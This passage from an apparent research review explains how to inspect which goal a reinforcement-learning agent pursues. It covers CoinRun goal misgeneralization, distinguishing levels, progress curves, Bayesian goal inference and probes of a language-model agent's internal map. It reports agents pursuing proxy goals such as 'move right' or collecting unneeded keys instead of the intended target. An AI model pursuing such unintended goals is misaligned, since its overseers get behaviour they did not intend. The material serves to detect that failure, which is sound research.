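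To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, although its value estimate peaked just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, even though the value estimate predicted reward at the wall. An inspector who maps only the value estimate will misidentify the goal of such an agent's behaviour.

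Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when even 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

#### Tracing predicted success to objects

Researchers also broke down a value estimate by object, using a CoinRun agent trained on the usual levels. They calculated how much each location in a hidden layer raised or lowered the estimate, then grouped the layer's channels into a few patterns. Many patterns matched recognisable objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws, so the breakdown showed what counted for and against success in each frame. At one point, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin.

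They tested the breakdown by editing the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other hazards did not rise. The pattern thus affected the agent's behaviour. But the unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when they were completely invisible, so the edited agent must still have had some other way of detecting them.

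This kind of breakdown depends on varied training. With only 100 training levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, apparently because the network had memorised the number of steps to the end. The patterns the network used responded to irrelevant background objects. In the training levels, such an estimate would produce a convincing progress curve even though it tracked no relevant objects.

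### Where candidate goals come from

In CoinRun, the agent's goal could be a place or a direction instead of the coin. Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggest other kinds of possible goals. In one, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape.

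In the other, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key earned it more rewards. When there were twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had become something like a goal in itself, rather than just a step towards opening chests.

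Brown and Young studied such preferences systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them again with a different object. The main analysis covers 108 agents. To measure each agent's preferences, they placed two objects in a maze, let the agent play 100 episodes and counted how often it reached each object first. They repeated this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

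The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, fitted so that the difference between two scores gives the probability of reaching one object before the other, much like the scores for Minecraft frames in *VLM-AR3L*. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training did not require this consistency, since most agents had never had to choose between two objects.

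Three patterns in the scores matter for an inspection:

- Shape usually drove the choice more than colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross mostly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly preferred red things. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.
- Preferences from the first training stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.
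- When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less.

The order of the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably, but a model that ignored the order predicted the choices almost as well as one that included it. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence of goals, with one learning algorithm, so the broad patterns are more reliable than the result for any single agent. Their agents usually preferred shape, while those in Langosco's maze preferred colour, so an inspector can't assume either preference in advance.

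### Comparing the candidates

These results lead to a procedure for finding out which goal an agent pursues:

1. List the candidate goals. Include everything that coincided with the reward in training, such as places, directions, colours, shapes and intermediate objects, as well as goals from earlier training stages.
2. Draw a progress curve for each candidate in ordinary levels. If two curves already differ there, those two candidates may not need a special level.
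3. Compare the attention on each candidate's object with the attention on an irrelevant object of similar size. Do this separately for the policy and the value estimate.
4. Build new levels in which the candidates lie in different directions, write down what each one predicts, and count where the agent goes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels of the last kind "distinguishing levels". It also checks the agent's performance in non-distinguishing levels, where the candidate goals still coincide, and its score on the rival goal in distinguishing levels. If an agent does badly on the intended goal but well on the rival, a lack of ability can't explain its low reward. For a game with keys and chests, where the rival goal is hard to define, the paper reports the average number of keys the agent carries. The agent can reach at most three chests in the distinguishing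 levels, so if it carries more than three keys, it is probably overvaluing them.

#### An invented example with a coin and a wall

Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 0 to 20, with a wall behind square 20 and a few hurdles to jump over. Each move takes the agent one square left or right. In training, the agent starts on square 0 and the coin lies on square 20. The coin and the end of the corridor are both 20 steps away at the start, and after ten steps to the right both progress curves are at 0.5. The two curves stay identical however long the agent plays these levels, so they can't show whether it is pursuing the coin or the end of the corridor.

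In a new level, the agent starts on square 10 and the coin lies on square 4. The coin is now 6 steps to the left and the end of the corridor 10 steps to the right. The agent runs to the right:

| Step | Square | Steps to the coin | Progress toward the coin | Steps to the end | Progress toward the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.00 | 10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | −0.33 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 | −0.83 | 5 | 0.50 |
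| 10 | 20 | 16 | −1.67 | 0 | 1.00 |

A coin-seeking agent would arrive at square 4 after 6 steps, with a progress of 1.00 toward the coin and −0.60 toward the end.

The attention profile supports the same conclusion. In the new level, 30% of the policy's saliency falls on the end wall and 5% on the coin, barely more than the 4% on an irrelevant gem of the same size.

In 200 such levels, the agent reaches the end first in 172, the coin first in 9 and neither in 19. Starting in the middle is also new to the agent, so the inspector runs another 200 levels with the same start and the coin back on square 20. The agent reaches the coin in 180 of them, which rules out the unfamiliar start as the main reason for missing the coin.

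The coin is no longer a plausible goal, but "reach the wall" and "move right" have so far predicted the same behavior. The inspector adds ten squares behind the wall and lets the agent pass through it. An agent whose goal is the wall should stop at square 20. If it continues to square 30, its progress toward square 20 falls from 1 back to 0, and "move right" is the better description. Moving right has no goal state, so the inspector has to count squares moved to the right instead of drawing a progress curve.

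#### How strongly a path favours one goal

The strength of such evidence can be calculated. Langosco and colleagues use the rule

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid \text{goal}) \cdot P(\text{goal})$$

where the last factor is how plausible the goal was beforehand. Suppose an agent with a goal steps toward it with a probability of 0.9 and away from it with a probability of 0.1. Ten steps to the right then have a probability of $0.9^{10} = 0.35$ if the goal is the wall and $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, if it is the coin. In a training level, the path of 20 steps has the same probability under both goals, $0.9^{20} = 0.12$, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

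The same calculation can show whether an agent pursues any of the listed goals. Random steps would produce ten moves to the right with a probability of only 0.001. For an agent that alternates between left and right, random steps are the better explanation, because its path has a probability of 0.001 under random steps and 0.000006 under either goal.

Langosco and colleagues tried a more elaborate version on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They replaced the random steps with a mixture of simple rules that react to the square ahead. The method correctly classified a path to the goal's old position as goal-directed and an incapable agent's wandering path as not goal-directed. They constructed these paths themselves, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games.

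In a bare corridor, an agent that always pressed "right" could also take this path. The hurdles help rule out that explanation, because the agent has to time its jumps to get past them.

#### Reading attention and progress together

The table applies to levels in which the candidates lie apart, and to one candidate at a time.

| Progress toward the candidate | Attention to its object | Likely reading | Next test |
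|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | High | The agent pursues this object, or something close to it | Move the object and see whether the agent follows |
| Rises | Low | The agent pursues a place or direction, or locates the object by another cue | Remove the object and see whether the path stays the same |
| Flat or falling | High | The object is a hazard or a landmark, it affects only the value estimate, or the agent can't reach it | Map the policy and the value estimate separately, and try an easier level |
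| Flat or falling | Low | The object is not the goal here, or the agent does not recognise it | Show the object as it appeared in training |

The CoinRun agent belongs in the second row if the candidate goal is the right-hand end of the level, the inspector maps only the policy, and the policy ignores the wall. The third row fits the frame in which Kim's untrained-looking agent turned away from an object with high saliency. These readings are provisional, and the tests in the last column should follow the intervention protocol.

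### When the measure itself confuses coin and wall

The example used exact distances from the rules of the game. A distance learned from recorded play can fail here, because it may have learned from the same levels as the agent. If the coin always lay beside the wall in those levels, a network trained to predict the number of steps to "the coin" could use either of them, or any mixture:

$$d = a \cdot d_{\text{coin}} + (1 - a) \cdot d_{\text{wall}}$$

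Every value of $a$ from 0 to 1 gives a perfect fit because the two distances are equal in every training example. More recordings from the same levels will not change this.

In the new level, with $a = 0.2$, the measure falls from 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2 at the start to 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.2 when the agent reaches the wall. The curve labelled "progress toward the coin" therefore rises to 1 − 3.2/9.2 = 0.65, although the agent has been moving away from the coin the whole time. With $a = 0.5$, the measure is 8 at both times, so the curve ends where it began.

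Comparing the curve with the agent's value estimate does not help, because the value estimate may have the same error. The CoinRun agent's value estimate peaked at the wall, so it would agree with a learned distance that also measured how far the agent was from the wall. Kim's classifier would have the same problem if every Bonus stood in front of a red wall. Saliency maps of the training levels are ambiguous too, because a coarse highlight at the end of the level can cover both the coin and the wall.

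Before using a learned measure, an inspector should therefore check it on pairs of states that differ in only one candidate goal. The measured distance to the coin should change when only the coin moves, but not when only the wall moves, unless that alters the route. If the measure fails this check, the inspector needs to train it on recordings of levels with the coin in other places. A scripted or random player can supply these, since they need not come from the agent under inspection. Langosco's agents improved when 2% of their training levels had the coin in other places, which suggests that a few such recordings may help considerably, but that result concerns agents and not distance networks.

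Armstrong and colleagues show another way to use new levels. Their agent collected images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving reward information. An algorithm then produced two reward functions that fitted the training levels but differed on the new images. One corresponded to the coin and the other to the right-hand end of the level. A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each and choose the coin.

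After further training in the new levels with the reward function a person had chosen, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions, without any human choice, reached 65.42%. This is useful to an inspector because one choice by a person settled which function was intended, which the training levels had not made clear. The algorithm belongs to a company and the paper does not explain how it finds the two functions, so other researchers can't easily reuse it.

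### Whether goals can be read from an agent's internals

The procedure uses behaviour to decide between candidate goals, and attention as supporting evidence. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either kind of evidence can reveal an agent's goal as an objective fact. They argue that a measurement of goal-directedness only shows how well a chosen model fits the agent.

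They argue that a goal can be stated at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and every added detail produces a new candidate. They also argue that different systems, or different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways, so there may be no common internal sign of it. Finally, a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse can be searching for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow.

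To support the second argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained a probe, a separate classifier, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance. The researchers conclude that goals have no unique signature in the weights, though they acknowledge that the choice of probe might explain the result.

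This tests a broad claim only narrowly, because the networks sorted points into classes and did not act, so their "goals" were only tasks. Goals are also especially hard to identify from weights, since swapping two neurons in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Probes for a single agent usually avoid this problem by reading activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular input. Kim's classifier read activations and identified the object in front of the agent with high accuracy. In one experiment, it kept improving after the researchers had frozen its weights, because ordinary reinforcement learning was making the agent's features better at separating the objects. However, it could not identify which object the agent was pursuing.

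#### Decoding a language model's map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural evaluation with probes. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a grid world as text and had to walk to a marked goal square. The researchers trained the probes, which are small networks, to predict from the model's activations what each square contained. They used these predictions to reconstruct the map that the model seemed to be using.

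These maps were right for about 70% to 75% of squares. They were blurry, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the best guess for the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. The agent made one of these moves 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map.

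Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Anyone inspecting a game-playing agent needs to make the same distinction. An agent might run past the coin because it has misjudged the coin's position or because it doesn't pursue coins, and its behaviour alone may not be enough to tell which.

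These numbers are weaker evidence than they first appear. The agent's moves were optimal on the true grid about 87% of the time, so the true grid predicted them better than the decoded map did. The researchers suggest this happened because they reduced each blurry map to a single position for the agent and one for the goal. Allowing several positions raised the agreement, but it also made more moves count as correct. The 57.9% figure also needs a baseline, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid, so even a wrong map will match some mistakes. Maps decoded from other episodes could provide that baseline.

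The text given to the model already marks the goal square. Finding the square's location in the activations shows that the model encodes it, just as a probe might find the location of a wall. The evidence that the model pursues the goal square comes from its moves. The moves also revealed an attraction to keys that the instructions did not mention. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

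The objection from precision still applies. Langosco and colleagues say that other goals could explain their CoinRun results, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left, and the permeable wall ruled out only some of these. An inspection can show that "move right" predicts an agent's behaviour better than "get the coin" in the levels tested, but it can't rule out a more precise description that predicts it better still. The mouse that searches for something yellow is an easier case, because an inspector can separate the colour from the object, as Langosco and colleagues did with the yellow gem. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful as long as researchers state their assumptions, which an inspector does by listing the candidate goals.

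Internal evidence would be stronger if changing the decoded goal location made the agent walk somewhere else. Arghal and colleagues made a first attempt to test this by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer, at the tokens their probes had read, had no effect. The agent's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing them at the grid tokens comes close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer may only copy over a different decision. It is therefore still unclear whether the decoded map guides the agent.
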